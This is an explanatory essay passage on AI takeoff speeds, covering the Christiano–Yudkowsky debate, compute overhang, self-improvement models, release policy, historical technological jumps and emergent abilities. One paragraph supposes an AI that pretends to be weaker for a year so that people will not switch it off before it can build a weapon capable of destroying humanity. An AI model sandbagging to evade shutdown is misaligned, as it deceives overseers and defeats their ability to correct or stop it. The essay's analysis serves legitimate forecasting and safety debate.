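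If Christiano is right, people will see the danger coming. They can test systems somewhat below human level, and governments will have time to get involved. But many companies and countries will have powerful AI by then, which makes the outcome harder for any one of them to control.

### Why progress might be abrupt

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered these arguments in 2021, in written comments and then in a long online conversation with Christiano. Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

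Yudkowsky thinks some inventions work only when the last piece is in place. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew properly, not a larger version of one that nearly flew. An earlier machine may have contained 95% of the same ideas but had far less than 95% of the effect.

His favourite example is the difference between humans and other apes. Alexander says that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI works the same way, several models in a row could be useful but limited, and the next could do almost anything.

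Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science or technology. Chimpanzees may have been only a few simple changes away from being much better at both, but those changes didn't help them enough to spread. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, sales jump from nearly nothing to millions. AI companies want their models to be useful and test them constantly, so they are unlikely to leave such an easy improvement unused for long.

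This is a good reply, and Alexander says it persuaded him not to put much weight on the comparison with apes. Yudkowsky's point still partly holds, because human evolution shows that a fairly small change in a brain can produce a large and general gain in ability. AI researchers could find such a change too, even if they are less likely than evolution was to miss it for millions of years.

Yudkowsky also argued that progress could be gradual and still look abrupt. In another of Alexander's examples, an AI system has an IQ of 200, its IQ doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they realise how close it is to that point, it should pretend to be weaker for a year. A company might release every intermediate model on schedule, but people would underestimate what those models could do.

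The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected fairly steady progress for a while. They eventually bet on how soon AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving slightly higher odds of it happening early. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is at best modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because a steeper but smooth trend would also have produced an early win.

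Five years later, each of them has some evidence in his favor. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, until they made programming much faster, and that is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to stay on trend until very late, and so far it has. Christiano's success matters more for release policy, because it means companies have had intermediate models to release. It is weaker evidence that they will still have them near human level, where Yudkowsky expects gradual progress to end.

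### A smooth curve can still be too fast

Progress is continuous if AI doesn't skip any levels of ability, but it can still be fast if each level lasts only a short time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

Suppose a company releases a model, spends four months studying how people use it and fixing what goes wrong, and then releases the best model it has by then. The table shows what happens if the ability of its models, measured for example by the length of task they can complete, doubles every twelve months, every four months or every month.

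| Doubling time | Gain per four-month cycle | Releases during a 16-fold gain | Cycle that would keep each gain at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26% | 12 | 4 months |
| 4 months | Twofold | 4 | About 40 days |
| 1 month | 16-fold | 1 | About 10 days |

All three curves are equally smooth, but the faster ones give the company fewer chances to learn. If it releases a model every four months and ability doubles every year, it gets twelve chances to learn on the way to a model 16 times as capable. It gets only one if ability doubles every month, because by the time it has finished studying one model, the next is already 16 times as capable. Releasing every ten days would bring back the twelve chances, but METR's standard evaluation alone takes one to two weeks.

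The middle row is close to the recent pace of public models. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and five points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

The economic researcher Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander was reviewing, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to 100%, weighted by their economic value. If a new model came out every four months, there would be nine releases in that time, each adding about nine percentage points on average. People would have several chances to notice a problem, but schools, courts and most employers would still be adapting to one model when the next two arrived.

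### Overhang and the case for moving early

Christiano's explanation of human evolution relies on an overhang, a store of unused potential that something suddenly releases. In AI, the overhang people usually worry about is unused computing power. If researchers work out how to build a much better model when there are already enough chips to train it and run millions of copies, its effects could arrive very quickly. If chips are scarce, researchers have to wait for factories to produce more.

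OpenAI used this idea in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay said that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI would arrive soon but then improve gradually. The full argument has three parts:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer, because safety research and government have more chance of keeping up.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because less computing power lies unused and fewer companies have to coordinate.
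3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments tend to act only when they see a problem.

A slow takeoff that began decades from now would be even safer, since people would also have more time before it. The argument is only that delay may make a slow takeoff less likely. Suppose a six-month pause today would shorten the takeoff by three months because chips and ideas built up during the pause. The pause would help if a month during takeoff was worth less than two months now, and would be a mistake if it was worth more.

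Critics say that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. If its speed depends mainly on the technology, moving early uses up preparation time without making takeoff slower. The argument for moving early is also convenient for a company that wants to move fast anyway. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to check whether its assumptions have held.

### What happened to the computing argument

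Astral Codex Ten recounts that in their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a future with hundreds of billions of dollars of AI investment as an example of things getting "pretty crazy". Investment has now reached that level, and companies have bought AI chips on an enormous scale since 2023.

The growth supports one part of OpenAI's argument, since companies are using the chips they buy instead of leaving them idle. Anthropic, for example, already keeps over 70% of its computing power for its own work, according to the leaked Situational Awareness letter. If it stopped serving customers altogether, it could increase the computing power for that work by at most about 43%, which would be useful but not a large overhang. A company whose customers used most of its chips could gain much more by doing the same.

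But the growth in chips weakens the idea that fast progress now leads to slower progress later. That idea works best if there is a fairly fixed supply of computing power to use up. ChatGPT's success attracted investment that paid for more chips, so moving early increased the supply and helped companies train better models. Progress on the Epoch index also sped up after the first reasoning models.

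Delaying training can still create an overhang while chip production continues. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year. If it stops large training runs for a year, its next run can be three times as large as its last one. That is a bigger step than either of two half-yearly increases of about 1.7 times each, although it only brings the company to the level it would have reached anyway. A pause that covers chips and research as well as training leaves much less to catch up on.

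The assumption about coordination has held up only in part. Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than they were when OpenAI wrote the essay, so an agreement among American companies would leave out stronger competitors. But OpenAI and Anthropic now both say they want to pace development, which neither was saying in 2023. The claim that time is worth more during takeoff has held up best. Amodei argues for slowing down now largely because models have become capable enough for researchers to learn something about dangerous AI by studying them.

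These arguments are a weak case for speeding up and a better one for using a slowdown well, because pausing releases or training does little good if other progress keeps accumulating in the meantime.

### How self-improvement could shorten the steps

Even with no overhang, recursive self-improvement could make progress abrupt, because each better model speeds up work on the next. In 2021 Christiano described a case in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the second happen within six months of it. Christiano considered this gradual, because AI that helps a little comes before AI that helps a lot. But if a company releases a model every four months, most of these doublings would happen between one release and the next.

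Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds, but if each causes 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Alexander doubts that the comparison works, because an AI system doesn't lose its earlier improvements the way a reactor loses neutrons. Any system that can keep improving itself will eventually become much more capable. How soon depends on whether its growing ability makes up for later improvements being harder to find.

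Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this balance as a number, *r*. It is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *r* = 2, the next two take about 4.2 and 3 months, and on paper an unlimited number of doublings fit into less than two years. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes six months. With *r* = 0.5, they take 6, 12 and 24 months, so the explosion fizzles out even though AI is doing all the work.

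Even when *r* is above 1, the need for computing power to test ideas and the time large training runs take could slow progress. If every doubling required a new three-month run, the doublings in the *r* = 2 example could get no shorter after the third. Companies could look for improvements that needed less training, but these might not be as good.

### What the current models assume

The AI Futures Project divides takeoff into three stages. AI first becomes able to do all of a company's coding. It then improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, it improves itself without needing human researchers.

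Taste matters so much in this model because better coding eventually stops helping. Without more chips, a company that writes experiments faster still can't run more of them, but it can choose better ones. In the simulations, a fast takeoff usually happens when taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some takeoffs last only months, while others stall and need more computing power to reach superintelligence.

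In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three. Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the rest are guesses. The model also leaves out data shortages, which could slow takeoff, and AI's help with making chips, which could speed it up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If chips are arriving no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Ajeya Cotra then assumed that this improvement depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, in the form

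algorithmic progress = √(research work × computing power).

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the result takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate was that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated 12 times, though people are not always good at judging how much a tool helps them. Cotra's estimate is very uncertain, and it would change a lot if experiments mattered more or less than researchers' work.

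Cotra's result can support either side of the takeoff debate. It suggests that AI is already contributing a great deal to research, and Cotra says that simply extrapolating the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. But it also suggests that computing power is a serious limit, since a tenfold increase in work has only doubled the speed of algorithmic progress. On the same assumptions, doubling that speed again would take another fourfold increase in work, to about 40 times the original amount, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

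Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also changed their forecasts after METR's report. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the acceleration METR had found.

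The acceleration had badly surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They have also erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. A model that needs such a large correction after one report can help show which assumptions matter, but its dates deserve much less confidence.

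Other forecasts vary widely. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%.

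People agree more about the shape of progress than about its speed. Even Mowshowitz, who expects progress to be very fast, says self-improvement won't begin at one fixed moment. As Christiano predicted, AI is already helping with research before it can take over the job. A dramatic jump, if one comes, is more likely to result from progress speeding up until people can't keep pace than from a single model that is suddenly far more capable than earlier ones.

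### What each takeoff means for release policy

If takeoff lasts many years and has no large gaps, frequent releases work well. Each model is a good guide to the next, and people have time to act on what they learn. Holding a model back can still help defenders prepare, but there is less need to do it for long. A rule against internal gaps barely slows companies down, since research with the previous model is nearly as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice fits this case best, because organisations can adapt at their own pace.

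If progress stays smooth but takes only months, a fixed release schedule no longer produces small steps. Holding models back makes the steps even bigger unless the company also slows its research. When ability doubles every month, a 90-day delay leaves the company's internal model about eight times as capable as the public one, compared with about 1.2 times when ability doubles every year. The internal gap therefore becomes much more important. Waiting periods and Patel's rule have an advantage over simply delaying release, because they slow the research that widens the gap. Resilience still helps, but people have to build most of it beforehand.

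If AI jumps past the intermediate levels, there will be no intermediate models to release. Earlier releases may have improved society's general defences, but people will have learned little from them about the new model. Restricting access could prevent misuse, but the company might still be unable to control the model. A 90-day public trial would itself be dangerous, and a waiting period would help only if the company could contain the model in the meantime. In this case Yudkowsky and Soares have the strongest argument, because the safest time to stop is before training the model.

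Nobody can be sure in advance which of these cases applies, so a schedule based on the calendar is risky. A company could instead decide how large a step it will take and how long it needs to study each one. If it allows gains of no more than 26% per step and needs four months for each review, its models can double in ability at most once a year. If its research moves faster than that, it has to slow the research down.

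## How often past technologies jumped

Christiano treats nuclear weapons as a big exception to a pattern of gradual progress, while Yudkowsky cites the aeroplane as an abrupt invention. AI Impacts tried to count such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers inventions from the pyramids to chess programs.

Researchers at AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each case they investigated, they looked for a measure with usable historical records. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They dropped many suggestions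 because nobody could find data.

### Turning a jump into years

The size of a discontinuity is calculated the same way as on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It equals the years of progress that a new record represents at the earlier rate, minus the years since the last record. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms, so that every doubling counts as the same amount of progress.

The hard part is deciding what the earlier trend was. The researchers judged by eye where it began and whether it was a straight line or an exponential curve, and leaned towards exponential when they were unsure. They kept using the old rate after one sudden advance and switched to a faster one only after two in a row. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new record a surprise.

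### Nuclear weapons, worked through

One kilogram of gunpowder, which dates from about the year 800, has the explosive power of 0.5 kilograms of TNT. One kilogram of hexanitrobenzene, which dates from 1942 and was the strongest explosive before nuclear weapons, has the power of 1.85 kilograms. That is a 3.7-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or one doubling about every 605 years.

Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945, scores about 4,500. It beat the previous record by a factor of about 2,400, or a little over eleven doublings. At 605 years per doubling, that increase would have taken about 6,800 years, but it came three years after the previous record.

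The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed trend, but the jump remains under any sensible one. A straight-line trend in explosives would give 3.8 million years by the same arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also tried an exponential curve without the gunpowder point, which still gave more than 3,000 years.

There may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness, though. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The first nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 including development costs. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but AI Impacts found no sign that early nuclear weapons were a cheaper source of explosive power. Which measure matters depends on the question. Power per kilogram determined whether one plane could destroy a city, because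 a bomber can carry only so much weight.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts research, offers an explanation for the jump in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015). Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and no fuel falls in the wide gap between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. A new technology can still start out badly and improve, as jet-powered cars did. But a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so Grace thought the first bomb could not have been feeble. A reader objected that very weak nuclear bombs are possible, and that the United States later built one equivalent to only ten tons of TNT. Another pointed out that even that bomb was far more powerful per kilogram than a chemical explosive, and power per kilogram is the quantity that jumped.

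### The ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Some of these events also caused jumps on related measures. The sizes below come from the project's data.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
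| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any object | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 6,800 |
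| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets that the United States shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 produced jumps that were less clear, usually because the earlier records were sparse or erratic.

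The published totals differ partly because they count different things. Grace gives 37 trends at the start and 38 at the end without explaining the difference, and the percentages are based on 38. According to the project's main page, 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years. That figure is a count of trends rather than events, and it includes jumps that were not robust. One event can also cause jumps in several trends. The pyramid, for instance, broke three different height records. The ten events therefore produced 14 large, robust jumps in 12 trends.

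### Why they happened

New physics explains the nuclear bomb and the ceramic, which belonged to a class of materials that physicists had not expected to work at such temperatures. Money also played a part, since the Manhattan Project cost about 1% of America's 1943 output, spread over a few years, though Grace thinks the physics would have made the first bomb enormously powerful on any budget. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* because he thought a ship five times as heavy as any other was a good idea. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and gave up accuracy and explosive payload for range.

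The transatlantic flight is more relevant to AI, because the jump came from gradual progress. The Wright brothers' plane could do about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years' worth of progress ahead of the ships. Planes then got steadily faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. That plane was four times as fast as the best liner.

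Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to go extremely fast to cross the Atlantic, and the first one to do so was bound to beat the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who had been watching rockets improve could have predicted this. So a jump on the measure people care about need not surprise those who follow the right components.

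Jumps also tended to come with a change of speed. Progress sharply changed pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors (materials that conduct without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising faster when reasoning models appeared. If this pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, which would be a bigger problem for a release schedule than a single large step. But Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and there are counterexamples, such as the great pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

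### The selection problem and Sempere's sample

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large, robust jump. That rate is far too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed abrupt. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. The researchers may have missed some jumps in trends they followed for only a short period, but that error is probably much smaller than the one from choosing trends that seemed abrupt.

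The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each and judged that 19 probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities, or 24% of the 50 technologies, seemed "big": aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA). Sempere guessed that a third of these twelve, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

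An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects had eight technologies in common, and that AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. This fits Sempere's guess of a third fairly well, though eight cases are very few. The researcher also pointed out that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump in at least one of them is more likely. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of the broad fields and 24% of the narrow ones.

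Another commenter disputed several of the twelve. A sudden rise in petroleum use, for example, doesn't show that people suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling. The MOSFET, the type of transistor behind Sempere's judgement, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and according to a further comment, computation per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate when it appeared. If even a few of these objections are right, the 24% is too high. The 8% is a guess based on it, but it is a better starting point than 32% because Sempere did not choose the technologies for their jumps.

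### From technologies to AI models

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate for large jumps extremely low and finds no convincing reason to expect more of them in AI. But the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it wrote this. By 2020, Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

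The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The best chess programs were never more than about five years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, was a few years ahead at most, but only two years of earlier contest results were available for comparison.

Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump somewhere in AI's history at about 30%, and admitted that the adjustment from the general rate was not principled. The commenter who disputed the list would give a much lower chance to the jump that worries people most, one just as AI reaches human level. A jump at a particular point is less likely than a jump at any point. Many people have worked on AI for decades, so they have probably found the easy improvements, and nobody can name a discovery that would do for AI what nuclear fission did for explosives. The last point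 is the weakest, since nobody could have named fission much before 1939 either.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. The *Great Eastern* partly supports them, because the size of its jump depends on the trend chosen. It was 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it belonged on the even steeper curve for warships. The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. In AI Impacts' data, features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for everything else. AI companies compete directly on general ability, so a particular skill that nobody was aiming for, such as finding flaws in software, may be more likely to jump than a broad index.

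A jump on some measure is also a poor guide to how much the world will change. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. Printing, on the other hand, produced no robust jump in the number or price of books, and penicillin produced none in deaths from syphilis. A commenter on Sempere's post concluded that the exercise was nearly useless, because almost anything looks continuous after enough digging in the archives. The commenter would rather ask how sudden a change was for outsiders, such as the Japanese under the Tokugawa shoguns, who had not been following Western shipbuilding. Members of the public who see only released models are in a similar position. We cannot estimate from the study how surprised they will be, because it measures what existed rather than what most people could see.

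Past rates also don't give a single figure for the chance that the next model will be a jump. Grace finds that large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year and made up 1.4% of new data points. For the thirteen record-setting AI models between September 2024 and June 2026, the yearly rate gives a chance of about 0.2% that at least one was a large jump, while the rate per data point gives about 17%. The results differ so much because decades passed between records in many of the old trends, whereas new AI records come every couple of months.

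A threshold of a hundred years is also too long for AI. One commenter imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. At the pace AI training was then growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate jump. Yet on recent trends, a model one year ahead could handle tasks about seven times as long as expected. Measuring jumps between AI models in years of progress still makes sense, but the thresholds have to be months or single years.

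## Whether AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A new model is usually better than the last partly because its developer used more computing power to train it. If developers could predict what abilities the extra computing power would produce, they could warn defenders about a dangerous one before the model existed, and a large jump between releases would not be a surprise. Developers can predict a model's average performance very well, but they are much worse at predicting particular skills, such as finding software flaws, and those skills matter most for misuse.

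### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was 90%, the loss is about 0.11. Developers average the loss over a large sample of text.

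The average falls along a smooth curve as training grows. In its simplest form, the scaling law is

loss = E + (k / C)^a

where *C* is the computing power used for training, *k* and *a* are constants that researchers fit to data, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If *a* were 0.1, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut the removable part by about 21%, whether the company started with a small model or an enormous one. According to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, or a ten-million-fold range.

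The scaling law works only if developers increase the size of the model and the amount of data together. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the two to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the result. They also explain that companies care so much about these curves because spending heavily on training is less risky when a company can estimate how much better the model will be.

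### Why a particular skill can still surprise

Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's average performance to the climate and its performance on one task to the weather. Any single task is a tiny part of what the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. If one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, a model could go from guessing those digits at random to getting every one right, and its average loss would fall by only about 0.00002.

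The table gives three early examples from the two papers. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% right below size 6; 8% at size 13 | 80% right at size 175 |
| MMLU, exam questions with four options (Gopher) | Under 30% right below size 6 | 60% right at size 280 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning (three model families) | No better than chance for GPT-3 at size 175 or Chinchilla at size 70 | Above chance for PaLM at size 540 |

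Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of cases, including the Word in Context test, which GPT-3 failed. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model, but a larger model of much the same design passed.

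Methods of using a model can also be emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters. Someone who tested this on small models in 2021 might have abandoned a method that today's reasoning models depend on.

These results are old, and current models do three-digit addition easily. GPT-3's addition score rose from 8% to 80% between two models, one more than thirteen times the size of the other. If OpenAI had also trained models of 30, 60 and 100 billion parameters, the rise would probably have looked more gradual. Wei and colleagues add that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, because better training data can produce it in a smaller model.

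### How strict scoring creates jumps

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*^10.

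| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

In a ten-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the whole task from about 11% to 60%. The average number of correct steps rises from 8 to 9.5, but this would look like a sudden new ability to someone who counted only finished tasks.

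Small tests make this worse. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used far more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They could also create jumps by changing the scoring. Networks that recognised handwritten characters improved smoothly under ordinary scoring, but appeared to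 jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

Their paper concludes that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but it explicitly leaves open the possibility that large models have real ones. Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the effect. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks.

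### Whether the jump is an illusion

For someone who needs the whole task done, the jump is real. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, and a cyberattack that fails at the ninth step has failed. On a ten-step task, as accuracy per step rises from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%, the chance of finishing rises from 11% to 20%, 35% and 60%. If a company released those four models one at a time, each upgrade would improve accuracy by the same small amount, but the last upgrade would raise the chance of finishing by almost three times as many percentage points as the first.

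How abrupt a jump in ability feels depends on who is using the model. An attacker who can see that an attempt has failed can try again. If the weaker model has an 11% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts give about a 68% chance of at least one success, so that model was already dangerous. It is also very useful to an expert who can correct a wrong step. The jump is largest for people who get only one attempt or can't tell a good step from a bad one, which probably describes many novices trying to do something dangerous.

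The scoring argument suggests how a developer could predict a new ability, though it doesn't make the ability harmless. If a model completes 11% of cyberattacks in a test but gets 80% of the steps right, the developer should expect the next model or two to complete far more of the attacks. The developer would miss this if it recorded only completed attacks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the same arithmetic around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If accuracy per step is *p*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time is

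ln(0.5) / ln(p)

or about 69 steps at 99% and 138 steps at 99.5%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. That is one way in which time horizons can keep doubling while scores on short tests seem to have stopped improving.

Their experiment also showed why the formula is a poor forecast on its own. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. A developer who extrapolated from accuracy on the first few steps would therefore overestimate how well a model does on long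 tasks.

### Thresholds and chance

Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave them twelve tests. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, covering exams and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. On the exams, this was still true when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right option, which can rise gradually.

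Past the threshold, though, scores climbed gradually. The start of the improvement was hard to predict, and a developer who tested its models often would have caught it early. The developer could also have used a scaling law to predict when the loss would reach 2.2. But it could not have known that 2.2 mattered until a model got there, and the number doesn't apply to models trained on different text. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will reach further thresholds.

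Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both sides of the dispute overlooked the role of chance. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that couldn't, with few in between. This split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

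The researchers found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of data that included exam questions. The retrained models with half a billion parameters again split into two groups, and those in the lower-scoring group had mostly failed to learn to answer in the required format. The version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time.

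This matters because a company usually can't afford to train its largest model more than once. Suppose a skill has a 30% chance of appearing at one size and a 70% chance at the next. If the two runs are independent, there is a 49% chance that only the larger model has the skill, which would look like a jump. There is a 21% chance that neither has it and a 9% chance that only the smaller one does. These studies used small models, and larger ones seem to learn a given skill more reliably, so chance probably matters most for skills that a new model is only barely able to learn.

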